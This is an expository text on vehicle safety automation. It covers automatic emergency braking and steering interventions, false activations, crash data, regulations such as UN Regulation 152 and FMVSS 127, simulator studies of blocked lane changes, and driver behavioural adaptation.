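A radar, a camera or both detect objects ahead. The computer follows each object from one reading to the next, assesses whether it is in the car's path and estimates the time to collision by dividing the distance by the closing speed, as TCAS II does to calculate tau. A car travelling at 50 km/h towards a stationary queue 30 metres away has about 2.2 seconds. The formula assumes a constant closing speed, so it overestimates the time when the car in front is braking. If two cars drive 15 metres apart at 50 km/h, the closing speed is zero, so the formula shows no danger until the front car slows. Designers therefore also allow for the front car's deceleration.

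The car responds in stages as the time to collision shrinks. *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent ‘Erroneous’ Behaviour* (Inagaki, 2011) describes a Japanese system that first tightens the seat belt and warns the driver, then brakes by itself if it determines that the driver is late. Many designs brake partially before they brake fully. Partial braking slows the car somewhat early on and does less harm than full braking if the computer is wrong. An early Mercedes-Benz system warned the driver about 2.6 seconds before the predicted impact, began partial braking at 1.6 seconds and began full braking at 0.6 seconds.

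Most systems also have brake support, which adds force when the driver brakes too gently. Brake support raises few questions of authority because the driver has already decided to brake. The rest of this section is mostly about braking that the driver hasn't started.

### The last moment to brake

A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a constant deceleration a needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. Dividing this by v gives the last moment at which braking can still avoid a stationary object, which is v/(2a) seconds before the impact would have happened. Hard braking on a dry road gives about 8 m/s²:

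| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Last moment to brake |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4 m | 0.5 s before impact |
| 50 km/h | 12 m | 0.9 s |
| 80 km/h | 31 m | 1.4 s |
| 100 km/h | 48 m | 1.7 s |

On a wet road that limits deceleration to 5 m/s², a car travelling at 50 km/h needs 19 metres to stop, so it has to start braking 1.4 seconds before it would otherwise hit the obstacle.

People take longer than this just to reach the pedal. In a much-cited review from 2000, Marc Green put the typical reaction time at about 0.7 seconds for drivers who expect to brake, 1.25 seconds for an unexpected but common signal such as brake lights, and 1.5 seconds for a complete surprise. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds has to notice the danger about 2.4 seconds before impact, when it is 33 metres away. A computer that needs a quarter of a second can detect it as late as 1.1 seconds before impact.

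Braking is still worthwhile when a car can't stop in time. If the car in this example starts braking fully only half a second before impact, it hits the object at about 33 km/h, with 42% of its original kinetic energy.

According to Inagaki, Japan's regulators at first limited automatic braking systems to reducing crash damage because they feared that drivers who expected the car to avoid every crash would stop paying attention. Inagaki doubted that drivers would rely on an emergency brake this way, since it acts for only a few seconds and a driver who trusted it wrongly would have no time to step in. The protection is soft, but as with Auto GCAS near the ground, there is little time to override a mistake.

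### When braking works better than a warning

Inagaki and Sheridan use automatic emergency braking in their mathematical argument that a machine should sometimes take authority. In their model of late action, the traffic is either unsafe (U) or safe (S), and the driver is either acting (A) or not acting (NA). Quotation marks indicate the computer's classification, so P("U"|U) is the probability that it classifies the traffic as unsafe when it is unsafe. The computer intervenes only if it classifies the traffic as unsafe and the driver as not braking.

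When the danger is real and the driver is doing nothing, a warning prevents the crash with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA) × P(driver acts | warning)

Automatic braking prevents it with probability

P("U"|U) × P("NA"|NA)

Automatic braking does not depend on the driver responding in time, so it can never do worse than a warning at preventing the crash. Its advantage is larger when drivers respond in time less often.

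An invented example shows how much a warning's timing matters. Suppose the computer recognises 95% of dangers and 99% of cases in which the driver isn't braking. Drivers take a median of 1.25 seconds to start braking, with the same relative spread as in the first reactor example. At 50 km/h, a warning 2 seconds before impact leaves them about 1.1 seconds to start braking, and only 40% do so in time. The warning therefore prevents 38% of crashes, while automatic braking prevents 94%. If the warning comes 3 seconds before impact, 91% of drivers respond in time and it prevents 85% of crashes.

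The computer can also act when it shouldn't. If the driver is already braking and the computer fails to notice, it adds unnecessary braking with probability P("U"|U) × P("NA"|A). Inagaki and Sheridan expect this to be rare, because a car can easily sense its own brake pedal, and the driver may notice only that the car slows a little harder than expected. The more serious mistake is to intervene in safe traffic, which has the probability

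P("U"|S) × P("NA"|NA)

This is the same for a warning and for braking, but false braking, which can get the car hit from behind, does more harm.

Waiting for more evidence would reduce these mistakes, but the delay would reduce the benefit of a warning more than that of automatic braking. This difference supports the staged design, in which the car warns the driver early on weak evidence and brakes later, once the evidence is strong.

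The model assumes that automatic braking always prevents the crash once it begins. This is true only if braking begins before the last moment shown in the table above, so the real advantage is smaller when the system brakes late or the road is slippery. The model also leaves out the harm from false braking, and the argument for giving the car authority to brake depends on how often false braking occurs.

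### Why false braking can outnumber real emergencies

Emergencies are so rare that even a very accurate computer can brake wrongly more often than correctly. Suppose one moment in 100,000 is dangerous, and the computer mistakes a safe moment for a dangerous one once in 10,000 safe moments. In 10 million moments, there would be 100 dangerous ones and about 1,000 safe ones that the computer misjudges. Even if it caught every danger, it would brake wrongly about ten times for each time it braked correctly.

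It hardly helps to check whether the driver is braking, because drivers in safe traffic usually aren't. The designer has to reduce the false-positive rate instead. That rate would have to fall from one in 10,000 to one in a million to get one wrong braking for every ten correct ones.

One way to reduce false braking is to require a radar and a camera to agree, much as reactor safety systems require agreement among channels. But the same object can cause both sensors to err, and if the camera couldn't detect a pedestrian in the dark, the car wouldn't brake even if the radar did.

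Ten false activations for each correct one might be acceptable if the false ones were short and gentle and each correct one saved a life, but would be unacceptable if every false one brought the car to a full stop on a motorway.

### What crash records show

The evidence is strongest for rear-end crashes. In 2025 the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US government, published a study of 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023. AEB cut crashes into the vehicle ahead by 49%. The reduction rose from 46% in the oldest models to 52% in the newest. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, had earlier estimated a 50% reduction.

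These estimates agree well, but they share a weakness. Researchers can't assign AEB to drivers at random, so they compare cars with and without it, and people who buy safer cars may drive more carefully.

One remedy is to compare two kinds of crash within each group of cars, one that AEB should prevent and one that it should not affect. If cautious drivers have fewer of both by the same proportion, the ratio between them stays the same. The estimate will be wrong if AEB also affects the second kind. Suppose AEB halves the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead but makes the car 20% more likely to be hit from behind. A study that compared the two would find a ratio of 0.5/1.2, or 0.42, and report a reduction of 58% instead of 50%.

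Results for pedestrians vary more. *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems on Pedestrian Crash Risk*, an IIHS study of models on which the system was optional, compared pedestrian crashes per insured vehicle year for cars with and without it, then checked the result against a type of crash the system could not affect. Cars with the system had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 30% fewer that caused injury, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022). The 2025 partnership study found a reduction of only 9% in crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. It covered more kinds of victims and many more models, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other, but 27% may be too high for the average car.

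Counting crashes also misses part of the benefit, because a pedestrian hit at 20 km/h instead of 50 still counts as a crash. In *Effects of Automatic Emergency Braking Systems to Reduce Risk of Crash*, Amin, Kullgren and Tingvall therefore set out to measure injuries as well as collisions, using Swedish data on pedestrians and cyclists.

### Darkness, speed and junctions

In an IIHS study, the odds of a pedestrian crash were 32% lower with pedestrian braking on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, and 34% lower on roads with limits of 30 to 35 mph. The study found no difference at night on roads without streetlights. It also found none at 50 mph (80 km/h) or more, according to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia (CHOP).

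These gaps matter because 77% of pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark. Some happen on lit streets, where the system does help, but it probably reduces deaths much less than it reduces crashes.

Newer cars perform better but are still unreliable. In 2025 the American motoring organisation AAA tested four sedans from model years 2024 and 2025 on a closed course at 25 mph, in daylight and in the dark. ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds* reports a marked improvement since AAA's 2019 tests. But Streetsblog USA's *‘Embarrassment’: Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Still Flawed at Night* (2025) reports that the cars still failed to detect an adult-sized dummy about 40% of the time after dark. Reflective clothing sometimes made detection less likely.

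At 25 mph, a car needs only about 8 metres to stop on a dry road, and its headlights reach much further. The cars therefore had enough light and distance to stop, so their weakness was probably in recognising the dummy. Better software could fix that, but track tests of four models can't show how the whole fleet performs.

AAA's 2026 tests covered junctions, where the other vehicle crosses the car's path instead of driving ahead of it. Automotive Fleet reports that all four 2026 models tested avoided collisions in standard junction scenarios, but three crashed in a scenario where another vehicle turned.

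### False braking and rear-end crashes

Cars from several makers have braked automatically when nothing was in the way. In October 2021 Tesla recalled nearly 12,000 cars after a software update caused false collision warnings and unexpected emergency braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, began investigating Honda in 2022 after hundreds of complaints that cars had braked with no obstacle ahead, and in 2024 it extended the inquiry to about 3 million vehicles.

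Trucks have similar problems. According to Land Line's *NHTSA*, the regulator opened an investigation of certain Freightliner trucks in May 2023 after 18 complaints, and the investigation was still open in November 2026. Some of the trucks had stopped completely in a traffic lane. Drivers have blamed other false activations on the shadow of an overpass and on guardrails in a bend.

Complaints are good evidence that a fault exists but poor evidence of how common it is. Many drivers never report brief, unnecessary braking, and some may report justified braking as a fault because they didn't see the danger.

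In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of IIHS published one of the few studies to measure how often cars with AEB are hit from behind. Cars with both a collision warning and AEB hit the vehicle ahead 50% less often than cars with neither, but were hit from behind 20% more often. Cars with AEB that worked only at low speed were hit from behind 12% less often than cars without it. If a car normally hits others from behind as often as others hit it, the 50% decrease and 20% increase together mean 15% fewer rear-end crashes.

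Correct braking could also contribute to the increase, not just false braking, because a car that stops just short of an obstacle it might otherwise have hit leaves the driver behind less room. The study covered early systems, and the risk should fall as more following cars have AEB too. Still, the study shows that a takeover can also harm people outside the car.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its self-driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The system was driving, with a human operator at the wheel to supervise it. Uber had limited the car's emergency braking because it worried about false activations.

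The NTSB found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded its record of her previous movements, so it could not predict her path correctly.

The system detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at about 43 mph (69 km/h). Uber had programmed a one-second delay at this point so that the system could check the danger or the operator could take over. After the delay, the system could brake hard only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it was to sound an alert and slow the car gently. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator had been looking down at a phone, and she braked only after the car had hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

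A car travelling at 43 mph and braking at 8 m/s² must start braking at least 1.2 seconds before impact to stop in time, according to the formula for the last moment to brake. Uber's system therefore had almost no margin when it recognised the danger. Braking at only 7 m/s² from that moment would still have cut the impact speed to about 25 km/h (15 mph), which pedestrians usually survive.

The Volvo also had its own AEB, which Uber switched off whenever the self-driving system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its AEB working. The car avoided Herzberg in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in showing that its system worked, but the difference is large, and Uber afterwards left the Volvo system on during tests.

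Uber's worry was reasonable, since a test car that kept braking hard unnecessarily would have endangered the traffic behind it. Its mistake was leaving the operator as the only protection. A surprised driver needs about 1.5 seconds to brake, but Uber's design gave its operator a fifth of a second.

### UN Regulation 152 and FMVSS 127

Regulators have to decide how much braking to require and how much false braking to tolerate. The two main rules for cars are UN Regulation 152, which the European Union and many other countries apply, and US standard FMVSS 127.

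| | UN Regulation 152 | FMVSS 127 |
|---|---|---|
| Speeds at which it must work for vehicles | 10–60 km/h | 10–145 km/h |
| Speeds at which it must work for pedestrians | 20–60 km/h | 10–73 km/h |
| Stationary car ahead | No contact up to about 40 km/h; from 60 km/h, impact at no more than 35 km/h | No contact up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
| False activation | The maker must show how the system avoids needless braking, for example at bends and roadworks | Two track tests |
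| Driver override | The driver must be able to interrupt the braking | No matching clause; limits on switching the system off |

Regulation 152 lets a driver interrupt the braking by any deliberate action that shows awareness of the danger, such as pressing the accelerator to the floor. It also normally requires a warning at least 0.8 seconds before emergency braking starts. Most surprised drivers need longer than that to react, so a driver who gets only the minimum warning mainly learns that the car is about to brake.

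In the American tests for false activation, the car drives between two parked cars and over a steel trench plate, the kind used to cover unsafe pavement during roadworks. Such plates reflect radar strongly. Testers will detect a car that brakes for the parked cars or the plate, but they learn little about how often it brakes wrongly overall. To show with 95% confidence that a model brakes wrongly less than once in 100,000 km, they would have to drive it about 300,000 km without a false activation.

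The EU has required all new cars to have AEB that responds to other vehicles since July 2024, and to pedestrians and cyclists since July 2026. In the United States, 20 carmakers promised in 2016 to fit low-speed AEB to nearly all new cars by 2022, and about 90% of new cars had some form of it by then. In its 2024 final rule, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA argued that this was not enough, because the great majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, the highest speed the promise covered. It estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives and prevent or lessen 24,321 injuries a year.

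Carmakers objected that the technology could not do what the rule required. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the industry's main trade group, sued in January 2025, and the court suspended the case the next month while the new administration reviewed the rule (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). The group warned that the standard would make cars behave erratically and confuse drivers, according to Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*.

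The timing partly supports that warning. The faster a car is going, the earlier it must brake to avoid a collision, but swerving 2 metres at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds at any speed. At 50 km/h, a driver who has not braked by the last moment has almost run out of time to steer as well, so the computer can safely assume a mistake. At 100 km/h, the computer has to brake 1.7 seconds before impact, when an alert driver may still be planning to change lanes. Auto GCAS avoids nuisance activations by waiting until any alert pilot would have pulled up, but a car at motorway speed can't wait until any alert driver would have acted and still stop in time.

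On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving large carmakers' deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency says that 2025 models had difficulty avoiding contact at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. It also asks for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. The 2029 deadline remains in force unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

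Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary, since carmakers already had more than five years to comply and most new cars have some form of AEB. The second reason is weak, because a car can have AEB and still fail the high-speed and night-time tests. But by NHTSA's own estimate, two years without the rule would lead to about 720 more deaths if carmakers improved nothing in the meantime, and fewer if they did.

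The poor results at night and at high speed call for different responses. A car that misses a pedestrian in the dark at 25 mph needs to get better at recognizing people, and a firm deadline would push carmakers to improve it. At motorway speeds, a stricter braking requirement could prevent crashes but also cause more false activations, and NHTSA needs the data it has requested to judge whether the benefit would outweigh the harm.

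## Steering interventions that evade obstacles or block lane changes

At motorway speed, a car can often steer around an obstacle when it is too late to stop. A computer that swerves could therefore wait longer before intervening than one that brakes, and would interrupt fewer drivers who were about to react themselves. But carmakers and regulators have given computers much less authority over steering than over braking.

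A computer can also steer to keep a car in its lane when the driver starts to move into another vehicle's path. This protects against the driver steering the wrong way, whereas an evasive swerve usually makes up for the driver reacting too late.

### The last moment to steer

To move sideways by a distance y at a constant sideways acceleration a, a car needs a time of

√(2y/a)

Steering a car 2 metres sideways at 6 m/s², which is hard but feasible on a dry road, takes about 0.8 seconds at any speed. Hard braking from 100 km/h has to begin 1.7 seconds before the car would hit the obstacle. The two times are equal at about 47 km/h, and below that speed the car can avoid the obstacle by braking later than it would have to steer.

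In town, steering can also start later than braking if the obstacle only partly blocks the way. Moving half a metre to clear a cyclist takes about 0.4 seconds, while braking from 50 km/h has to start 0.9 seconds before impact. In *Comparison of Steering Interventions in Time-critical Scenarios*, Purucker, Neukum and Schneider (2015) used a simulator to study interventions that steered the car away from a cyclist or from another car leaving a parking space.

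The formula makes steering look better than it is, because after 0.8 seconds the car is still moving sideways at almost 5 metres per second. Stopping that movement by steering back equally hard takes another 0.8 seconds and another 2 metres. The car ends up 4 metres to the side, which is more than the width of a typical motorway lane. If the car has only 2 metres of room, the whole manoeuvre takes about 1.2 seconds, and steering can start later than braking only above about 67 km/h. Tyres also need a moment to build up sideways force.

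### Why a swerve is harder to authorise

The computer has to check much more of the road before swerving than before braking. Braking keeps the car in its lane and makes any remaining crash less severe, whereas a swerve keeps most of the speed and helps only if the space beside the car is empty. If the computer overlooks a motorcyclist there, it saves one person by hitting another who was in no danger. It also has to look far ahead for oncoming traffic, because two cars approaching each other at 100 km/h on a country road get about 90 metres closer during a 1.6-second swerve.

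A needless swerve can also do more harm than needless braking, because it can cause a head-on crash or take the car off the road.

Drivers have their hands on the wheel, so they feel a steering intervention at once and can resist it. When they notice a danger late, they tend to brake rather than steer, so they may not have been considering a swerve when the system makes one.

Inagaki lists the guidelines of Japan's Advanced Safety Vehicle project, which brings together carmakers, researchers and the government. Under these guidelines, a system should, among other things, act in line with the driver's intent and let the driver override it. A computer can meet both conditions when it helps with a swerve the driver has begun, but blocking a lane change opposes the driver's immediate intent, even if the driver would be grateful afterwards.

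### Systems on sale and the rules for them

Most evasive steering systems on sale act only after the driver starts to swerve. They then add torque to help the car turn far enough and straighten up again. Ford, Mercedes-Benz, Toyota and Volvo have all sold versions. Because the driver decides whether to swerve and in which direction, these systems raise as few questions of authority as brake support does.

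Fully automatic evasive steering starts the manoeuvre without waiting for the driver. In 2017 Lexus introduced a version on its LS saloon that can steer around a pedestrian, within the lane, if braking alone would not be enough. The handbook chapter *Steering and evasion assist* describes an earlier Daimler research car. The car used a pair of cameras to find crossing pedestrians, combining software that recognises people with software that detects moving objects.

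UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment, has covered emergency steering since 2018. As introduced, its main conditions were:

- The system may intervene only when it detects a risk of collision.
- It must not steer the car off the road or into another road user.
- It must not cross a lane marking, except to bring back a car that is already drifting or changing lanes.
- Where there is no marking, it may move the car no more than 0.75 metres to that side.
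- The driver must be able to override it with a force of no more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag.
- It must alert the driver no later than the start of the intervention.

These conditions allow an automatic swerve around a cyclist at the edge of the lane, but not a swerve into an empty lane to avoid a stopped lorry. The regulation therefore gives up much of steering's advantage over braking at high speed to keep the car out of other road users' paths. The conditions also require soft protection, which the driver can override, unlike the hard limits on an Airbus.

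Consumer tests mostly reward bringing a car back into its lane. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, tests whether a car steers back when it moves towards an oncoming or overtaking vehicle. In 2017 it also announced plans to reward automatic emergency steering. The EU has required emergency lane keeping on all new cars since July 2024, but the requirement is aimed at unintentional drifting. Ordinary lane keeping usually does not intervene when the driver indicates, so it does little to prevent lane changes that are deliberate but dangerous.

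### When the wheel turns by itself

A driver who feels the wheel move unexpectedly may grip it tightly or turn it back, which engineers call counter-steering. If the computer adds 5 newton metres of torque to the left and a startled driver applies 5 to the right, the car goes straight. The 50-newton limit lets a driver correct a mistaken swerve, but a startled driver can also cancel a correct one without deciding to.

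A computer can intervene by setting the steering angle and applying whatever torque that takes. Ercan, Carvalho and colleagues warn in *Torque-based steering assistance for collision avoidance during lane changes* that controlling the angle may unintentionally take final authority away from the driver. They propose controlling the torque instead, so that the driver's effort still affects the steering.

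A steer-by-wire car can also briefly disconnect the steering wheel from the road wheels. *Road-Departure Prevention in an Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Situation* (Katzourakis, de Winter and colleagues, 2014) compared this with advisory torque in a simulator, where drivers had to swerve around an obstacle without leaving the road. The advisory torque changed the forces on the steering wheel but had no significant effect on the car's path. When the computer corrected the angle of the front wheels regardless of what the driver did, the car stayed on the road. But drivers kept turning a steering wheel that no longer had its usual effect, and some hit the obstacle as a result. Disconnecting the wheel prevents drivers from overriding the computer's correction by counter-steering, but it also makes it harder for them to steer around anything the computer has not dealt with.

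### The equations for an unsafe lane change

Inagaki and Sheridan's model of wrong action uses the same symbols as their model of late braking, but the computer makes its two checks in the opposite order. It first looks for signs of whether the driver is about to change lanes (A) or not (NA), then checks whether the change would be unsafe (U) or safe (S). Quotation marks again indicate the computer's classification. Inagaki and Sheridan assume that errors in the two checks are independent.

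If the driver is starting an unsafe lane change, a warning prevents the crash with probability

P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up | warning)

Soft protection, which makes the wheel stiffer, prevents it with probability

P("A"|A) × P("U"|U) × P(driver gives up | stiff wheel)

Hard protection does not depend on the driver giving up, so its probability is simply

P("A"|A) × P("U"|U)

Hard protection can therefore never prevent fewer crashes than the other two. But all three wrongly oppose a safe lane change equally often, with probability

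P("A"|A) × P("U"|S)

Suppose, for illustration, that the computer recognises 90% of lane changes and 95% of unsafe situations, and misclassifies 2% of safe situations as unsafe. Drivers give up 70% of the time when warned and 80% of the time when the wheel stiffens. Out of 1,000 lane changes, 10 are unsafe:

| Support | Unsafe changes stopped, of 10 | Safe changes opposed, of 990 | Cost of opposing a safe change |
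|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 6.0 | 18 | Annoyance |
| Soft protection | 6.8 | 18 | Extra effort |
| Hard protection | 8.6 | 18 | The driver cannot change lanes |

If drivers always push through a stiff wheel when the system is wrong, hard protection stops 1.7 more unsafe lane changes than soft protection but also prevents 18 safe ones. If every unsafe change would have ended in a crash, hard protection does less harm overall unless preventing a safe change causes an equally bad crash more than about one time in ten. That would hardly ever happen on a quiet motorway, because the driver could just wait.

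The exceptions are emergencies in which the driver needs the other lane to escape. In Inagaki's example, a petrol tanker just ahead brakes suddenly, and the driver is too close to stop, but the car's computer blocks a lane change. The model's categories do not capture this case well. Even if the computer has correctly detected another car approaching, scraping that car may be far better than hitting the tanker. A sudden swerve also looks much like a careless lane change, so a computer that monitors only the adjacent lane could block the escape.

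False classifications are hard to reduce. Inagaki and Sheridan note that engineers tend to prefer a false alarm to a missed danger, and that no single threshold suits drivers who differ in skill and in how they see risk. Because the computer has to infer the driver's intention early, it will also sometimes respond when the driver does not plan to change lanes. An unneeded warning is a nuisance, but the driver may never notice unneeded silent protection, because drivers feel the resistance only when they turn the wheel.

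But when the protection is silent, a driver who does turn the wheel may not know why it has stopped working. *Driver Behavior Monitoring. Part I. Application to Adaptive Automation Implementation* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) assigns level 6.5, which is meant to avoid automation surprises, to steering protection that alerts the driver as it starts, and level 7 to silent protection. The designer has to choose between more needless alerts and more confused drivers.

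### Simulator studies of blocked lane changes

Inagaki and Itoh (2006), in *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring*, tested warnings and automatic action on ten students aged 21 to 24. The students drove a moving simulator at about 80 km/h around a motorway circuit with two lanes in each direction. Every three seconds they had to answer a sum aloud, which left them less attention for the traffic.

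In one scenario, roadworks closed the driver's lane while a faster car approached in the blind spot of the next lane. The automatic action was to cancel the driver's steering and keep the car in its lane. In another, the other lane was closed, and a car from it cut in ahead and braked hard. Here the automatic action was to brake. Each student met each danger twice with each kind of support:

| Danger | Crashes without support | With a warning | With automatic action |
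|---|---|---|---|
| Car in the blind spot | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 (steering block) |
| Car cutting in ahead | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 (braking) |

The students rated the steering block about as effective as the warning but significantly less acceptable. When the car cut in, they rated automatic braking and the warning about equally on both measures. Inagaki and Itoh concluded that the warning was better for the lane change and automatic action for the missed braking.

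The difference between one crash and three could easily be chance. All the students drove without support first, so practice may explain some of the improvement. The experiment is stronger evidence that drivers disliked the block than that the block worked less well than a warning.

In *Support by Warning or by Action*, Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) compared the same three conditions, probably in the same experiment. They found that both kinds of support prevented accidents, but acceptance depended on the context. Inagaki and Sheridan later cited this work for their conjecture that people dislike being stopped from doing what they want. They also wrote that the block prevented accidents better than the warning. The crash counts above do not support that claim, although the 2006 paper leaves out one of the three scenarios.

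The 2007 paper suggests another explanation for the dislike. Participants accepted a takeover as long as it could not cause an automation surprise. Drivers can see a car that has just cut in, so the reason for automatic braking is obvious. They cannot see a car in the blind spot, so when the steering wheel suddenly has no effect, they cannot tell why. The other 2006 paper supports this explanation, since it reports that participants did not always appreciate protection that had reduced their accidents if they did not understand its purpose.

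The designer should make the protection softer if drivers mainly dislike being thwarted, but a hard block with a clear explanation might be acceptable if they mainly dislike being surprised.

*Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) compared a warning with soft protection when drivers had little time or information. Both helped, but the warning sometimes failed to keep drivers safe, and drivers who reasoned wrongly about the situation could undo the benefit of soft protection. For example, a driver who has just watched one car pass might assume that the stiff wheel is a late reaction to that car, and push through it into a second car that was hidden behind the first.

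Later results also suggest that drivers do not always reject a hard block. Itoh and Inagaki (2012), in *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change*, compared a warning, heavier steering and a block that cancelled the driver's steering. The block prevented more collisions than the heavier steering, and drivers found it as acceptable as the other two. In all these studies, the computer had identified the danger correctly, so they do not show how drivers would feel after a few mistaken blocks.

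### What happens outside the system's limits

Alzamili (2020), in *Design and Evaluation of Semi-automated Steering Interventions for Avoiding Collisions*, tested what happens when the computer lacks information about some dangers. In the first of three simulator experiments, 24 drivers used a steering wheel that resisted with up to 9.6 newton metres of torque when they began an unsafe lane change. Overcoming that torque on a typical wheel takes about 50 newtons of force at the rim, close to the limit in Regulation 79. Another 24 drivers had a system that automatically blocked the lane change by disconnecting the steering wheel and keeping the car in its lane.

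Each driver faced two dangers that the system could handle and two beyond its limits. In one of the cases beyond its limits, a fast car approached from behind, outside the system's detection range. In the other, the system detected a motorcycle in the blind spot and opposed the lane change, but then the car ahead stopped suddenly. Braking alone could hardly prevent a collision, so the driver had to steer.

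| Danger and crash | Stiff wheel | Automatic block |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limits, with a vehicle in the next lane | 6 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Within the limits, with the car ahead | 1 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Beyond the limits, with a vehicle in the next lane | 23 of 48 | 20 of 48 |
| Beyond the limits, with the car ahead | 9 of 48 | 20 of 48 |

The block did best against the danger it was designed for, but beyond its limits drivers hit the car ahead more than twice as often as those with the stiff wheel. The tanker example raises a similar problem. If no event involved both kinds of crash, the block led to 4 fewer crashes within its limits and 8 more beyond them. If all crashes were equally severe, it would reduce harm overall only if the dangers it could handle were more than twice as common as those it couldn't. The numbers are too small to estimate that ratio precisely, but a designer needs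 to know how often each kind of danger occurs to judge whether the block would help.

Drivers with the block also braked later, and they turned the disconnected wheel further when the danger was beyond the system's limits. Alzamili suggests that the automatic action distracted them, since they could no longer tell from turning the wheel where the car was going. Drivers accepted the block more than the stiff wheel when the danger was within the system's limits, and less when it was not. Their acceptance seems to have depended on whether the protection suited the danger, as well as on whether they or the system had final control.

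### Matching the force to what the driver can see

Alzamili's second experiment tested an adaptive system that combined the two kinds of protection. It stiffened the wheel if the driver could see the other car through the window or in a mirror, and blocked the lane change only if the car was entirely in the blind spot. Four groups of ten drivers had, respectively, the adaptive system, the stiff wheel alone, the block alone and no support.

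All three systems reduced collisions compared with no support. The block brought the car back to its lane fastest, in 1.16 seconds on average, compared with 2.07 for the adaptive system, 2.55 for the stiff wheel and 3.15 without support. But drivers took longer to brake with the block than with the stiff wheel or the adaptive system. Drivers trusted and accepted the adaptive system most.

This is a good argument for situation-adaptive autonomy, because the computer takes full authority only where the driver lacks the information to use that authority well. But the adaptive system still uses a hard block when a vehicle is in the blind spot, so it does not solve the problem of the car ahead stopping suddenly.

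Drivers also have to learn a system that behaves differently from one occasion to the next. In the third experiment, 42 people drove on four days over a month, first without support and then with the adaptive system. After reading a short manual, they had 67% fewer crashes than without support, where a crash meant coming within one second of a collision. After fuller instruction and practice, they had none. Training probably helped, but repetition may account for much of the gain, because the same people faced similar dangers every week and there was no untrained comparison group.

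### Sharing the wheel through force feedback

The computer stiffens the wheel only in an emergency, but with haptic shared control it adds small forces to the wheel throughout the drive. The driver can feel which way the computer is steering and can give way or push back. An emergency force should then surprise the driver less, because the driver already knows how the computer's steering feels.

Simulator results support part of this idea. In Alzamili's second experiment, drivers with the stiff wheel made the smallest steering movements during dangerous lane changes, which suggests that the force guided them. In another simulator experiment, drivers taking back control from an automated car steered more steadily when the computer shared the steering with them for a while than when it just stopped steering. But the driver and computer pushed against each other more in the most urgent manoeuvres,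 where cooperation matters most. The advisory torque that Katzourakis and colleagues tested also did not keep cars on the road in an emergency.

Force feedback also causes trouble in ordinary driving if the computer always steers towards the middle of the current lane, because it then resists even safe lane changes. Newer designs are meant to detect when the driver wants to change lanes and guide the car towards the new lane. In a simulator, one such design made lane changes smoother without requiring much more effort from the driver. But if the system mistakes a glance or a small movement of the wheel for a decision to change lanes, it will push the car towards a lane the driver didn't mean to enter.

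## Whether protected drivers take more risk

A car that brakes or steers itself in an emergency will prevent fewer crashes if its driver goes faster or pays less attention because of the protection. Researchers call this behavioural adaptation. It could affect any protective system, and some researchers worry that fighter pilots will fly more aggressively if they expect Auto GCAS to save them. Most of the early evidence comes from anti-lock brakes, which became common in cars long before automatic emergency braking.

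When a wheel is about to lock, anti-lock brakes release it and brake it again, many times a second. The driver can then steer while braking hard, and on many surfaces the car stops sooner. *Auto Safety and Human Adaptation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a German prediction that fitting these brakes to every car would cut serious crashes by 10 to 15%. The prediction was based on such improvements and assumed that drivers would keep the same speeds and distances.

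### The Munich and Oslo taxis

The German researchers Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested that assumption on Munich taxi drivers in *Improved safety through improved technical measures*. They randomly assigned drivers to taxis with and without anti-lock brakes, so careful drivers could not choose the safer cars. They collected crash records for 1981 to 1983 and studied driving and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

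Taxis with and without anti-lock brakes crashed about equally often, though in different ways. Gerald Wilde, the Canadian psychologist whose theory the trial was meant to test, reports in his 1994 book *Target Risk* that the taxis had 747 crashes in all. Those with anti-lock brakes had a slightly higher rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Observers posing as passengers also rated the driving on 113 rides, without knowing which taxis had the brakes. The drivers didn't know they were being rated. Those with anti-lock brakes took bends more sharply, kept to their lanes less accurately and got into more conflicts with other traffic.

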